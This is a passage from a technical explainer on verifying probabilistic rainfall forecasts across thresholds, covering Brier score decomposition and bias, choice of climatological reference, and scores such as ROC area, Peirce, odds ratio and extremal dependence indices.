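| 10 mm | 0.00114 | 0.0321 | 0.0725 | 0.016 | 0.443 | 0.427 |
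| 20 mm | 0.00100 | 0.00769 | 0.0224 | 0.045 | 0.343 | 0.299 |
| 30 mm | 0.000778 | 0.00262 | 0.00859 | 0.091 | 0.305 | 0.214 |

By skill score, Chi0 performs better at 5 mm than at 30 mm, the reverse of what its raw Brier scores suggest. Its Brier score at 30 mm was a tenth of its score at 5 mm, but only 21% lower than the climatological forecast's, compared with 48% lower at 5 mm.

Dividing by UNC also reverses the trend in miscalibration. Chi0's raw MCB halves between 5 and 30 mm, but UNC falls by a factor of 15, so miscalibration as a share of UNC rises from 1.2% to 9.1%. Miscalibration cancels about 2% of what Chi0 gains from discrimination at 5 mm and 30% at 30 mm.

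The skill score falls by 0.265 between 5 and 30 mm, mostly because discrimination weakens (0.186), with greater miscalibration accounting for the other 0.079. Perfect recalibration would raise the skill score at 30 mm to about 0.31 at most, still well below the 0.48 at 5 mm.

Chi0's lead over the other two methods at 30 mm, which looked tiny in the raw scores, can be split into components in the same way:

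| Method, above 30 mm | MCB/UNC | DSC/UNC | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi0 | 0.091 | 0.305 | 0.214 |
| CSG0 | 0.121 | 0.282 | 0.161 |
| GEV0 | 0.135 | 0.257 | 0.122 |

Chi0 has the best calibration and the best discrimination. Slightly more than half of its lead over CSG0 comes from better calibration, while its lead over GEV0 comes about equally from the two components. Miscalibration cancels more than half of GEV0's gain from discrimination. Without it, GEV0's skill score would rise to 0.26, above Chi0's current score. At 5 mm, by contrast, the three skill scores lie between 0.44 and 0.48, and recalibration would hardly change them.

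Dividing by UNC changes comparisons between thresholds but not the ranking of methods at a single threshold, because all methods have the same UNC there.

### Few events inflate the components

Estimated components are less certain than three decimals suggest, and they tend to be biased. MCB, for example, tends to be too high. Suppose a forecaster's 60% forecasts are exactly right in the long run. Over 20 such days, the event should happen 12 times on average, but by chance it may happen 10 or 15 times. The squared gap between forecast and frequency then averages 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012. This gap is included in MCB even though the forecasts are calibrated.

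Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard estimates overstate MCB and understate UNC, and that they can err either way on DSC. They also show that no decomposition can be entirely free of bias, but they propose one with smaller biases. Write nₖ for the number of days in group k and N for the total. The correction, as Siegert writes it out, first computes

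S = (1/N) Σ gₖ(1 − gₖ) × nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

leaving out groups with only one day. It subtracts S from both MCB and DSC, and then adds p(1 − p)/(N − 1) to both DSC and UNC. These changes cancel, so the components still add up to the same total.

In the 100-day example, S is 0.005, so the correction halves MCB from 0.010 to 0.005 but lowers DSC only from 0.046 to 0.043. The Dresden temperature forecasts show the same pattern, with MCB falling from 0.00091 to 0.00041 and DSC from 0.0542 to 0.0537. Siegert estimates that the corrected Dresden MCB has a standard error of about 0.00045, which is larger than the value itself, so ten years of daily forecasts were not enough to tell whether the method was miscalibrated.

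The correction can overshoot and produce a negative MCB, for which Ferro and Fricker recommend an adjustment. In Siegert's simulation of 250 forecasts, repeated 100 times, the correction reduced the average error in MCB from +0.0032 to −0.0012, but the corrected estimates varied slightly more between runs.

The bias matters most for rare events. Since g(1 − g) is never more than 0.25, ten large groups can add at most about 2.5/N to the expected MCB, or 0.0003 for the 8772 German cases. This limit is the same at every threshold, but it is 0.2% of UNC at 5 mm and 3.3% at 30 mm. Some of the nearly eightfold growth in Chi0's relative miscalibration could therefore be due to chance.

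With monotone regression, the bias can be larger than this, because the method chooses its bins after seeing the outcomes. In the ten-day example, the forecast of 0.90 became a bin of its own with a frequency of 100% because the event happened that day. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition*, warns that the usual decomposition of an observed score overstates what recalibration could achieve. The possible skill scores of 0.31 for Chi0 and 0.26 for GEV0 are therefore probably too high. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* also describes this bias and attributes it to fitting and evaluating the regression on the same observations.

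Medical researchers have the same problem when they check predictions of disease. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, study measures that average the absolute error instead of the squared error. In their illustration, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while a true error of 0.045 appears as 0.047, so the bias is worst for well-calibrated predictions. They warn that a model can look less well calibrated for a small group of patients than for a large one, even if it is equally good for both. Similarly, forecasts for a threshold with 76 events can look less well calibrated than equally good forecasts for one with 1380.

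The skill score is largely unaffected by this bias. If recalibration looks too good on the sample, MCB and DSC are too large by the same amount, so the error cancels in DSC − MCB. Chi0's skill score of 0.214 at 30 mm is therefore more reliable than its two components, 0.305 and 0.091, although it is also based on only 76 events.

### What equal skill means

The skill score removes the p(1 − p) scaling that made the raw Brier scores impossible to compare across thresholds. At every threshold, the climatological forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The zero point still depends on the choice of reference climatology.

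The skill score fixes the two ends of the scale, but equal scores between them may not reflect equal quality at different thresholds. A score of 0.3 may be modest for light rain and close to the best achievable for heavy rain. Chi0's fall from 0.48 to 0.21 could mean that the method handles heavy rain less well, but a forecaster who understands the weather equally well at all thresholds might show a similar fall.

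## Which climatology should the forecast be measured against?

A skill score depends on its reference as well as on the forecast. The last section compared Chi0 with a forecaster who gives a 15.7% chance of rain above 5 mm every day at each of the 12 German stations. Gross and Möller deliberately mixed dry and wet stations, so anyone who knows which stations are wetter can beat the constant 15.7% without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather. Some of Chi0's skill score of 0.48 therefore probably comes from differences in rainfall between stations, and the size of this effect is different at 30 mm. The fairest reference is usually the base rate for the place and time of year of each forecast, though estimating it requires long records.

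### Two islands where nobody can forecast

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands. Forecasters there can know each island's climate but can't predict its daily weather. On the first island, each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean α and standard deviation 1. On the second, the mean is −α. The event being forecast is a maximum temperature above zero. Each day's forecast is a 100-member ensemble drawn from the same distribution as that island's weather but independent of the weather that day. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island for each value of α.

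The forecasts contain no information about which days will be warm, so their skill should be zero. The Brier skill score is about zero when α is zero, but it rises as α grows and the two climates move apart. This happens because the usual calculation takes its reference from the two islands together, where the event happens on half of all days, and so compares every forecast with a constant 50%. With α = 1, the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and the ensembles give roughly these probabilities. They easily beat the constant 50%, and the skill score is about 0.46. With α = 2, the rates are 98% and 2%, and the score is about 0.91, although the forecasts are still useless to anyone living on either island.

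### How much skill pooling creates

The size of this false skill follows from algebra that has already appeared twice. Suppose a forecaster always states the local base rate, pₖ at place k. The Brier score at that place is pₖ(1 − pₖ). Averaged over all places, it is

p(1 − p) − Var(pₖ)

where p is the pooled base rate and Var(pₖ) is the variance of the local base rates, with each place weighted by its share of the cases. Measured against the pooled base rate, this forecaster has a skill score of

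false skill = Var(pₖ) / (p(1 − p))

All of it appears in the discrimination component, since local base rates are perfectly calibrated. Here is the calculation for an invented pair of stations, one wet and one dry, with equally long records:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate at the wet station | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Base rate at the dry station | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Pooled base rate p | 0.175 | 0.01025 |
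| Var(pₖ) | 0.0156 | 0.000095 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.144 | 0.0101 |
| False skill | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The wet station has 6 times as many events as the dry one at the low threshold and 40 times as many at the high threshold, but the false skill at the high threshold is less than a tenth as large. With two equally long records, neither station's base rate can differ from the average base rate p by more than p itself, so the false skill cannot exceed p/(1 − p), which is tiny for a rare event. If all the events fall within 1/K of the cases, the false skill is (K − 1)p/(1 − p). The false skill can therefore be large for a rare event only if nearly all the events happen in a very small part of the sample.

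Pooling also affects forecasts with real skill. If S is the skill measured against local base rates and F is the false skill, the pooled skill score is

1 − (1 − F)(1 − S)

At the low threshold in the table, a forecaster with a local skill of 0.40 gets a pooled score of 0.46, and one with 0.30 gets 0.38. Pooling overstates the skill of both and narrows the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.09. Hamill and Juras point out that very different climates can make good and mediocre forecasts hard to tell apart. On their islands with α = 2, a forecast with a local skill of 0.5 would score about 0.96, only slightly more than the 0.91 for a forecast with no local skill. The two forecasts would still rank in the same order.

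The published components are pooled over all 12 German stations, so the exact false skill is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from plausible base rates. Suppose that rain exceeds 5 mm on 7% of days at the three dry stations, 12% at the six intermediate ones and 32% at the three wet ones. These rates match the pooled rate of 15.7% and give a false skill of 0.07. For 30 mm, rates of 2.5% at the wet stations and 0.32% elsewhere match the pooled 0.9% and give 0.01. Measured against these local rates, Chi0's skill score would be about 0.44 instead of 0.48 at 5 mm, and still about 0.21 at 30 mm. The fall in skill between the two thresholds would shrink from 0.265 to about 0.23, so pooling probably accounts for only a small part of it.

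### Wet places count for more

Local base rates remove the false skill, but a combined score still gives some places more weight than others. Hamill and Juras showed this with a second pair of islands, where the event was a temperature above 2. The forecasts were again useless on the first island but good on the second, where forecast and observed temperatures had a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of temperature was 1 on the first island and varied from 1 to 3 on the second, where the event became more common as the standard deviation increased.

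One of their measures was the equitable threat score (ETS), which is used for yes-or-no forecasts. It divides the number of hits by the number of cases in which the event was forecast or observed, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a random one about 0.

| Standard deviation on island 2 | Event frequency, island 1 | Event frequency, island 2 | ETS, island 1 | ETS, island 2 | ETS, combined |
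|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 26% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the event is about equally common on both islands, and the combined score is close to the average of the two. In the second row, nearly all the hits come from island 2, and the island where the forecasts are useless barely affects the combined score.

The Brier skill score has the same property. With a local reference, the combined score is an average of the local skill scores, weighted by each place's number of cases times pₖ(1 − pₖ). In the invented pair of stations, the wet station has 82% of the weight at the low threshold and 98% at the high one. If the forecasts have a local skill of 0.5 at the wet station and 0.2 at the dry station at both thresholds, the combined score is 0.44 at the low threshold and 0.49 at the high one. The forecasts seem to improve for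 heavier rain, although their skill has not changed at either station.

Such effects can be large in real rainfall forecasts. Hamill and Juras examined January and February forecasts from 1979 to 2003 for the contiguous United States, on a grid with a spacing of about 32 km. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours, forecast one to two days ahead. When they pooled the hits, misses and false alarms from the whole country, the ETS was 0.415. When they instead sorted the grid points into six classes by how often the event happened there, scored each class separately, and averaged the scores weighted by the number of grid points, it was only about 0.28.

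A map of the scores explains the difference. The forecasts scored well in the south-east and along the west coast, where winter rain above 5 mm is common, and poorly in the north-western Great Plains, where it is rare. Most grid points scored far below 0.415. The lower figure describes the typical grid point better, but the gap of 0.135 may not all be false skill, because the forecasts may really have been better in the wetter regions. A yes-or-no score also behaves differently from the Brier skill score, so the gap cannot be used to correct Brier-based results.

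Unequal weighting can also make a combined score too low if the forecasts are best where the event is rare. In Hamill and Juras's experience, overestimates are more common.

### Local references, local averages and percentiles

One remedy is to calculate the climatological score for each place from its own base rate, then average these scores to get the reference. For the first pair of islands, this brings the skill score back to zero, within sampling error, but the wetter places still carry extra weight.

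Averaging the local skill scores solves both problems. If two places have equally many cases and skills of 0 and 1, the result is 0.5. But local skill scores can be very unstable at high thresholds. The German stations averaged only about six days each with more than 30 mm. At a station with one such day in 731, a single false alarm with a forecast probability of 50% would lower the skill score by 0.25. At a station with 30 such days, it would lower the score by less than 0.01. A station with no such days has no skill score, because p(1 − p) is zero. Grouping places with similar base rates, as Hamill and Juras did for the United States, is a compromise that gives each group more events than a single station has.

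The threshold can also vary from place to place. The event could be rain above the local 95th percentile, the amount that only 5% of days at that place exceed, instead of rain above a fixed amount such as 20 mm. Every place then has the same base rate, so geography creates no false skill and every place has equal weight. If the percentile also varies with the date, the same holds for seasons. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2019), in *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models*, used a related method for temperatures in Hannover. They subtracted the seasonal normal from each day's temperature before applying a threshold, so that an extreme could occur at any time of year.

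Percentiles make scores comparable across places but not across thresholds, because the raw Brier score still falls as the threshold rises. Rainfall above the 95th percentile has a base rate of 5% and a climatological Brier score of 0.0475, while rainfall above the 99th has a base rate of 1% and a score of 0.0099. A forecaster with a skill score of 0.2 for both events would have raw Brier scores of 0.038 and 0.0079.

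Percentile events may also be of little use to the people who receive the forecast. If a town's drains overflow at 30 mm, its engineers need the probability of at least 30 mm, whether that is the local 99th percentile or the 99.9th. In a dry climate, a high percentile may be too little rain to notice, and the median is zero wherever more than half of all days are dry.

The percentile that defines heavy rain can come from the observations alone, or separately from the model and the observations. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, take it from the observations and apply the same threshold in millimetres to forecast and outcome. A model that is too dry then predicts too few events and scores worse. Defining forecast events by the model's own 95th percentile and observed events by the observed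 95th percentile gives both the same number of events, so the dry bias no longer affects the score.

Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How Neighbourhood Scores Reflect Forecast Error*, recommends removing this bias when using the Fractions Skill Score, which compares how much of a neighbourhood is above the threshold in the forecast and in the observations. Antonio shows that a forecaster can often raise this score by predicting too much rain. Percentile thresholds prevent this. Detecting errors in how often an event is forecast requires a different score, and Antonio suggests one with a climatological reference. Such errors matter a great deal for warnings at a fixed level in millimetres.

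### What recent forecasting systems use

Researchers still use very different references. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) tested an early machine-learning ensemble from Google DeepMind. Yuval and colleagues combined a conventional atmospheric model with neural networks. *Radar Maxima* is the German weather service's product for heavy hourly rain. *QuantWeather* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) forecasts rainfall three to six weeks ahead.

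| Source | Event | Climatological reference |
|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Surface weather beyond a percentile for each grid point | One base rate for all locations, from the test data |
| Yuval and colleagues | Rain above a percentile for each grid point and day of the year | Past observations from the same place and time of year |
| *Radar Maxima* | More than 5 mm in an hour | Base rate of the test sample from 399 stations |
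| Chen and colleagues | Rain in the top fifth for each grid cell and date | About 20%, from the 20 years before the test |

In GenCast's tests of surface extremes, local percentiles remove most of the harm from using a single global base rate, which resembles the mistake in the island experiment. Some seasonal false skill can remain, because the percentiles were the same all year and the hottest 1% of cases fall mostly in summer. If they all fell in one quarter of the year, a forecaster who knew only the season would have a skill score of 0.03. For the hottest 0.1%, it would be 0.003. The tests did not cover rain, because Price and colleagues doubted the quality of the precipitation data and kept it out of their main results.

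For *Radar Maxima*, the pooled base rate probably doesn't inflate the skill much either, because the event is so rare. A gauge records more than 5 mm in an hour on about one day a month, or roughly one hour in 800. Even if all these hours fell within a tenth of the sample, the false skill from pooling would be only about 0.01. The comparison with the raw weather model has a different weakness, which is that the two forecasts are scored on different events. *Radar Maxima* scores the raw model against individual gauges, but the finished product against a high rainfall value within 40 km, which exceeds 5 mm about three times as often. Each score uses the base rate of its own event as the reference. The raw model has little skill beyond 12 hours, while the product keeps significant skill up to 21 hours, the longest forecast it makes. Part of this difference comes from calibration and part from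 the easier event, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The choice of climatology matters most when skill is low, as it is for QuantWeather. For the wettest fifth of cases, its Brier skill score in 2022, averaged over the globe, was 0.046 three weeks ahead and 0.042 six weeks ahead. Over land the scores were 0.101 and 0.094. False skill of 0.11, as in the invented pair of stations, would be more than double the global score. With a separate threshold for each cell and date, the reference probability is about 20% everywhere, so the model gets no credit for predicting that the tropics are wetter than other regions. Chen and colleagues leave out cells where the threshold for the wettest fifth is no more than 0.005 mm, because an event there would hardly count as rain.

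A strict reference can also show where a forecast stops being useful. Yuval and colleagues found that their model had a better Brier score than ECMWF's ensemble for rain above the 95th percentile on all 15 forecast days, but did worse than the local climatology after day 7.

### How much should the reference know?

Place and season are easy to justify as part of the reference, since anyone can look them up years in advance. Today's weather is harder to justify, because saying that tomorrow will be like today is already a forecast, though a very simple one, which meteorologists call *persistence*. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* compares three references for forecasts scored by mean squared error. The best combination of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, so the same forecasts get a lower skill score when measured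 against it.

For Hannover, Siegert and colleagues defined the event partly by today's weather. They made a forecast only on days when the temperature anomaly was still below the threshold, and used the base rate for those days as the benchmark. The forecaster therefore gained nothing by predicting that a heatwave already under way would continue. The right benchmark depends on its use. Someone deciding whether to pay for a weather model should compare it with the best cheap alternative, while someone comparing thresholds mainly needs the same kind of benchmark at each one.

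### The test period or earlier records

A base rate can come from the same days as the forecasts or from earlier records. The two usually give slightly different skill scores. Brier's ten forecasts from the first section have a skill score of 0.55 against the sample's own base rate of 30%, and 0.57 against the 20% that an earlier study might have found.

The sample base rate is a slightly unfair reference because nobody could have known it in advance. For independent days, its Brier score is too low by a fraction 1/n on average, where n is the number of days. This is negligible for a whole sample of 8772 cases. With a separate base rate for each station and calendar month, however, n is only about 61 in the German data, and the score is about 1.6% too low. Hamill and Juras therefore prefer a long independent record. Where none exists, they suggest cross-validation, which estimates the base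 rate from days other than those being scored.

A climatology taken from earlier records may not match the test period, because the climate has changed or the weather that year was unusual. If the records give a rate of 10% but the event happens on 20% of days in the test period, a forecaster who states 20% every day has a skill score of 0.06. If the rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, a forecaster who states 1% every day scores less than 0.003. An outdated climatology therefore raises the score more for the more common event. The gain is sometimes deserved, because a long-range forecast that correctly predicts an unusually wet season has real skill. Using the event's frequency in the test period as the reference would hide part of that skill.

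Using the sample base rate also has a theoretical drawback. The Brier score is proper, but Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the skill score is not when its reference comes from the sample. Each day's outcome then changes the denominator, p(1 − p), as well as the forecast error. Suppose a station has six events in the first 730 days of a 731-day record, and the forecaster believes the last day has a 30% chance of heavy rain. If the event happens, p(1 − p) increases, so any error on that day counts for less. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill score by stating 27% instead of 30%. With 100 events already among 999 days, the best statement would be 29.8%, so there is almost no incentive to misstate the probability in large samples. If the reference comes from independent data, the denominator is fixed and the skill score is proper.

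### Does zero mean no skill?

A forecast can have a negative skill score and still contain useful information, even when it is measured against the right climatology. The raw ensemble for Niamey in the last section had good discrimination, but its calibration was poor enough to push its skill score below zero.

Forecasts without any information can also have skill scores well below zero. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 at every threshold. In the German data, this gives a skill score of −0.89 at 5 mm and −28 at 30 mm, although the forecast is equally uninformative at both. An ensemble of m independent random draws from the correct climatology does less badly. Its expected skill score is −1/m at every threshold, or −0.10 for 10 members and −0.02 for 50.

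In 2004, S. J. Mason objected to a reference that gives unskilled forecasts negative scores, because it can also make a forecast with some skill look worthless. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, Mason proposed a reference that depends on the forecasts, so that all unskilled forecasts have an expected score of at least zero. With this reference, however, a positive score no longer proves skill. Müller and colleagues replaced the constant base rate with a random ensemble the same size as the one being tested. This corrects for the small number of members but not for other kinds of unskilled forecast.

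Ideally, all forecasts without skill would have the same expected score. Meteorologists call a score with this property *equitable*. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a proper score for probability forecasts cannot be equitable, and a forecaster who knows only the base rate shows why. Write S₁(f) for the score of a forecast f when the event happens and S₀(f) for its score when it does not. A constant forecast f then has an expected score of

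(1 − p)S₀(f) + pS₁(f)

For a score to be equitable, its expected value must be the same for every f. For it to be strictly proper, the expected value must be lowest only at f = p when the forecaster believes that the probability is p. The expected score cannot meet both requirements. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove this by comparing the slopes of S₀ and S₁. The ratio of the slopes must be −p/(1 − p) for all forecasts if the score is equitable, but −f/(1 − f), which changes with the forecast, if it is proper. Their proof covers scores that are averages of separate daily scores. They expect the same conflict in skill scores that use the sample base rate, but have not proved it.

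Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important than equitability, which they regard as largely irrelevant for probability forecasts. They suggest asking whether a forecast beats the best unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is a constant forecast of the true base rate. A clearly positive skill score against a good local climatology is therefore evidence of skill, while a negative one may only mean that the forecasts need recalibration.

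## Which other scores can be read across thresholds?

The ROC area, the Peirce skill score, the odds ratio and the extremal dependence indices avoid the Brier score's direct dependence on the base rate because they use only how often warnings come before events and before non-events. The logarithmic score and economic value still depend on the base rate, but they are more useful for rare events because the first gives more weight to small probabilities and the second to a particular user's costs. None of these measures makes forecasts for 5 mm and 30 mm fully comparable.

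### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

A yes-or-no warning has four possible results. Finley's tornado forecasts produced 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2680 correct rejections. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of events that had a warning, here 28/51 = 0.549. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of non-events that had a warning, here 72/2752 = 0.026. F differs from the share of warnings that were false alarms, which was 72%.

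Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a measure *base-rate independent* if it depends only on H and F. In their example, a system has H = 0.55 and F = 0.05 in a period when the event happens in 100 of 1000 cases. In a second period, the event happens in 300 of 1000 cases. If the system and the type of weather stay the same, so do H and F, but the share of correct forecasts drops from 91% to 83%. Base-rate-independent measures therefore suit comparisons between wet and dry years.

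Raising the threshold changes the event itself as well as how often it occurs. Days with more than 30 mm may come from different weather than days with 6 mm and may be easier or harder to predict, so H and F can change too. Ferro and Stephenson point out that even a base-rate-independent measure can fall to zero as the threshold rises.

### The ROC area

To turn a probability into a warning, a user chooses a decision threshold, such as "warn at 20% or more". Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms. The ROC curve (relative operating characteristic) plots the hit rate (H) against the false alarm rate (F) for every decision threshold. The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)* explains that the curve follows the diagonal, where H = F, for forecasts no better than guessing, and bows towards the top left corner for skilful ones. The area under the curve is 0.5 for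 guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen event day had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen non-event day, with ties counting as half. The ten invented days used earlier for monotone regression included three event days, with forecasts of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, and seven non-event days, which makes 21 pairs. The event day had the higher forecast in 16 of them, so the area is 16/21 = 0.76.

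Adding a second copy of each non-event day lowers the base rate from 30% to 18% and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.168, but leaves the ROC area at 0.76. Adding seven dry days with a forecast of 0% instead would raise the area to 0.88. Easy cases can therefore improve the ROC area too, as can pooling wet and dry regions.

The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. In the ten-day example, dividing every probability by ten leaves the area at 0.76 but worsens the Brier score to 0.27, well above the 0.21 scored by a constant forecast of the base rate. For single locations, Pic (2026) recommends comparing ROC curves only after monotone regression. This raises the area in the example to 0.86, though with so few days part of the gain is due to chance.

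According to Gneiting, Vogel and Walz, the World Meteorological Organization requires the measure for evaluating long-range forecasts, and ECMWF uses it in a supplementary headline score for extreme wind.

### Why half the curve can be missing

*On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events* (Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, 2021) compares ECMWF's 50-member ensemble forecasts of more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours with station observations around the world from September 2019 to August 2020. The base rate was about 1%. Each forecast probability was the share of members above the threshold, so the lowest nonzero probability was 2%.

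The slope of the ROC curve shows what this does to the area. Take the days with a forecast probability t, and suppose the forecasts are calibrated. These days contain events and non-events in the ratio t to 1 − t, while the whole sample has them in the ratio p to 1 − p. Including these days in the warnings therefore moves the curve up and to the right with a slope of

[t/(1 − t)] / [p/(1 − p)]

The slope of the ROC curve is above 1 for days with more than the usual risk and below 1 for days with less. With M members, the lowest probability above zero is 1/M. If the base rate is also 1/M, the slope has only just fallen to 1 at the point for that probability. Drawing the rest of the curve, roughly its upper right half, would require ranking the days with below-average risk, but the ensemble gives them all 0%. A straight line to the top right corner replaces the missing part. With 50 members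 and a base rate of 1%, more than half of the curve is missing.

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson found that, as a result, the probability of more than 20 mm had a larger straight-line area for predicting 50 mm than the probability of more than 50 mm did. Suppose no member exceeds 50 mm on either of two days, but 12 members exceed 20 mm on the first day and none do on the second. The 50 mm probability is zero on both days, but the 20 mm probability is higher on the first day, which is correctly ranked as riskier.

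One can instead fit a smooth curve through the available points and extend it to the corner. The usual method assumes that the forecast variable follows one normal distribution before events and another before non-events. By this fitted area, the 50 mm probability was slightly better than the 20 mm one. The two areas also disagreed about several changes to the forecasts:

| Change to the 50 mm forecasts | Straight-line area | Fitted area |
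|---|---|---|
| Forecasting one day ahead instead of five | +4.8% | +4.2% |
| Adding random local variation to each member | +4.5% | no change |
| Adding it twice, to give 100 values | +7.9% | no change |
| Using 50 original members instead of 10, with 50 processed values in both cases | +7.4% | +1.5% |

The random variation represents differences in rainfall within a model grid box. It spreads out the ensemble, so more days get a probability above zero, but it adds no information about which days are riskier. Even so, adding it improves the straight-line area almost as much as making the forecast four days later does.

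Ben Bouallègue and Richardson recommend calculating both areas. The straight-line area measures what users get from the probabilities as issued, and the fitted area estimates what better processing could achieve. They also ranked days with a 0% forecast by the ensemble's mean rainfall. This brought the straight-line area close to the fitted one, so much of the missing discrimination was already in the ensemble.

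In tests with different base rates, the straight-line area dropped for events rarer than about 3%, while the other two estimates rose slightly. The apparent loss of discrimination came from counting members. For events rarer than 1%, the straight-line and fitted areas were too uncertain to be useful. In the German data, raw ensemble counts would show the same apparent loss of discrimination at 20 mm (base rate 2.3%) and 30 mm (0.9%). Chi0's fitted distributions avoid the ties that counting members creates because they distinguish between small probabilities.

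### The Peirce skill score

The Peirce skill score dates from 1884, when Charles Sanders Peirce proposed it in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. It is simply

PSS = H − F

Finley's Peirce score is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52. A constant "no", a constant "yes" and, on average, random warnings all score zero. Finley therefore ranks above the constant "no", even though it had a higher share of correct forecasts. Ebert and Milne argue that only one existing skill score is adequate for rare and severe events, and Baggio and Muzy cite them in support of the Peirce score.

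For probability forecasts, the score depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which a warning is issued. Adding a warning on a day with probability q raises the expected hit rate by q/(np) and the expected false-alarm rate by (1 − q)/(n(1 − p)), where n is the number of days and p is the base rate. The first increase is larger whenever q is above p, so the best decision threshold for calibrated forecasts is the base rate, as Baggio and Muzy note. For rain above 30 mm at the German stations, that means warning whenever the probability exceeds 0.9%.

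Such a low threshold can produce many false alarms. Suppose there are 100 events in 10,000 days. A forecaster with 50 hits and 50 false alarms has a Peirce score of 0.49. One with 80 hits and 990 false alarms has a score of 0.70, despite giving 12 false alarms for every hit. Because there are 9,900 non-events, 990 false alarms raise F to only 0.10. *Verification of Rare Extreme Events* (Stephenson, Casati and Wilson, 2004) likewise warns that forecasters can raise the score for rare events by warning too often.

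### The odds ratio

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Göber, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Fairplay in the verification of operational quantitative precipitation forecasts*, use odds to separate the forecaster's contribution from the weather's. Before any forecast, the odds of a tornado in Finley's sample were 51 to 2752, or 0.0185. A warning multiplied them by H/F = 21, giving 28 to 72, or 0.39. A forecast of no tornado multiplied the odds of no tornado by (1 − F)/(1 − H) = 2.16, raising them from 54 to 117.

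The odds ratio is the product of the two multipliers:

OR = H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H))

The odds ratio equals hits times correct rejections, divided by misses times false alarms. It is 45 for Finley's forecasts and about 1 for random warnings. The base rate cancels because the starting odds of an event and of a non-event are reciprocals.

The odds ratio is infinite if a station has no misses or no false alarms, which can easily happen when there are only a few events. It also doesn't measure how often the forecaster warns, so a system that rarely warns and one that warns too often can have the same odds ratio.

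### Why older scores go to 0 or 1

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, explain how such measures change as the threshold rises. They assume that the hit rate H falls as a power of the base rate p, H ≈ κp^δ, and that the ratio of warnings to events approaches a constant. Random warnings issued as often as the event occurs have H = p, so δ = 1. A better forecaster has a smaller δ, so the hit rate falls more slowly.

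The next table shows scores for an invented forecaster with H = √p who issues exactly as many warnings as there are events. The equitable threat score (ETS), from the last section, compares hits with the number expected by chance. The final column gives the extremal dependence index (EDI), which the next subsection explains.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Share correct | ETS | Peirce score | Odds ratio | EDI |
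|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 5.2 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 12 | 0.34 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.9998 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 102 | 0.33 |

As the event becomes rarer, the share of correct forecasts approaches 1 because nearly all cases are correct rejections. The ETS and the Peirce score approach 0 along with the hit rate. The odds ratio grows without limit because the forecaster's hits, relative to those of random warnings, rise from 2.5 times as many at the highest base rate to 100 times as many at the lowest.

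The Peirce score and the odds ratio measure different things, so both trends are correct. As the threshold rises, the forecaster misses a growing share of events while doing increasingly better than chance. This is how Göber and colleagues could find more skill for heavy British rain than for light rain when most traditional scores showed the reverse. Anyone who claims that skill rises or falls with the threshold therefore has to say which measure they used.

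### The extremal dependence indices

Stephenson and colleagues wanted a score that would settle at an informative value as events become rare. Their extreme dependency score uses the hit rate and the base rate, but anyone who always forecasts the event gets a perfect 1. Ferro and Stephenson replaced the base rate in the formula with the false-alarm rate:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

They also proposed a symmetric version, SEDI, which does not change if one swaps the labels "event" and "non-event":

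SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

EDI and SEDI both lie between −1 and 1, and random warnings score about 0. For the system with H = 0.55 and F = 0.05, EDI is 0.67 and SEDI is 0.71, whether the event happens in 10% or 30% of cases.

For rare events, F is close to p if there are as many warnings as events. If the hit rate then falls as p^δ, EDI approaches (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). In the table, δ is one half, so the limit is one third. A system whose hit rate falls more slowly has a higher limit, so EDI can distinguish two systems even at thresholds where both Peirce scores are almost zero.

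Warnings can become less useful while the EDI stays almost the same. In the last two rows of the table, the hit rate falls from 10% to 1% but the EDI hardly changes. Its limit also depends only on the exponent δ, so two systems with the same exponent approach the same limit even if one always has twice the hit rate of the other. Ferro and Stephenson acknowledge that the multiplier κ may matter too.

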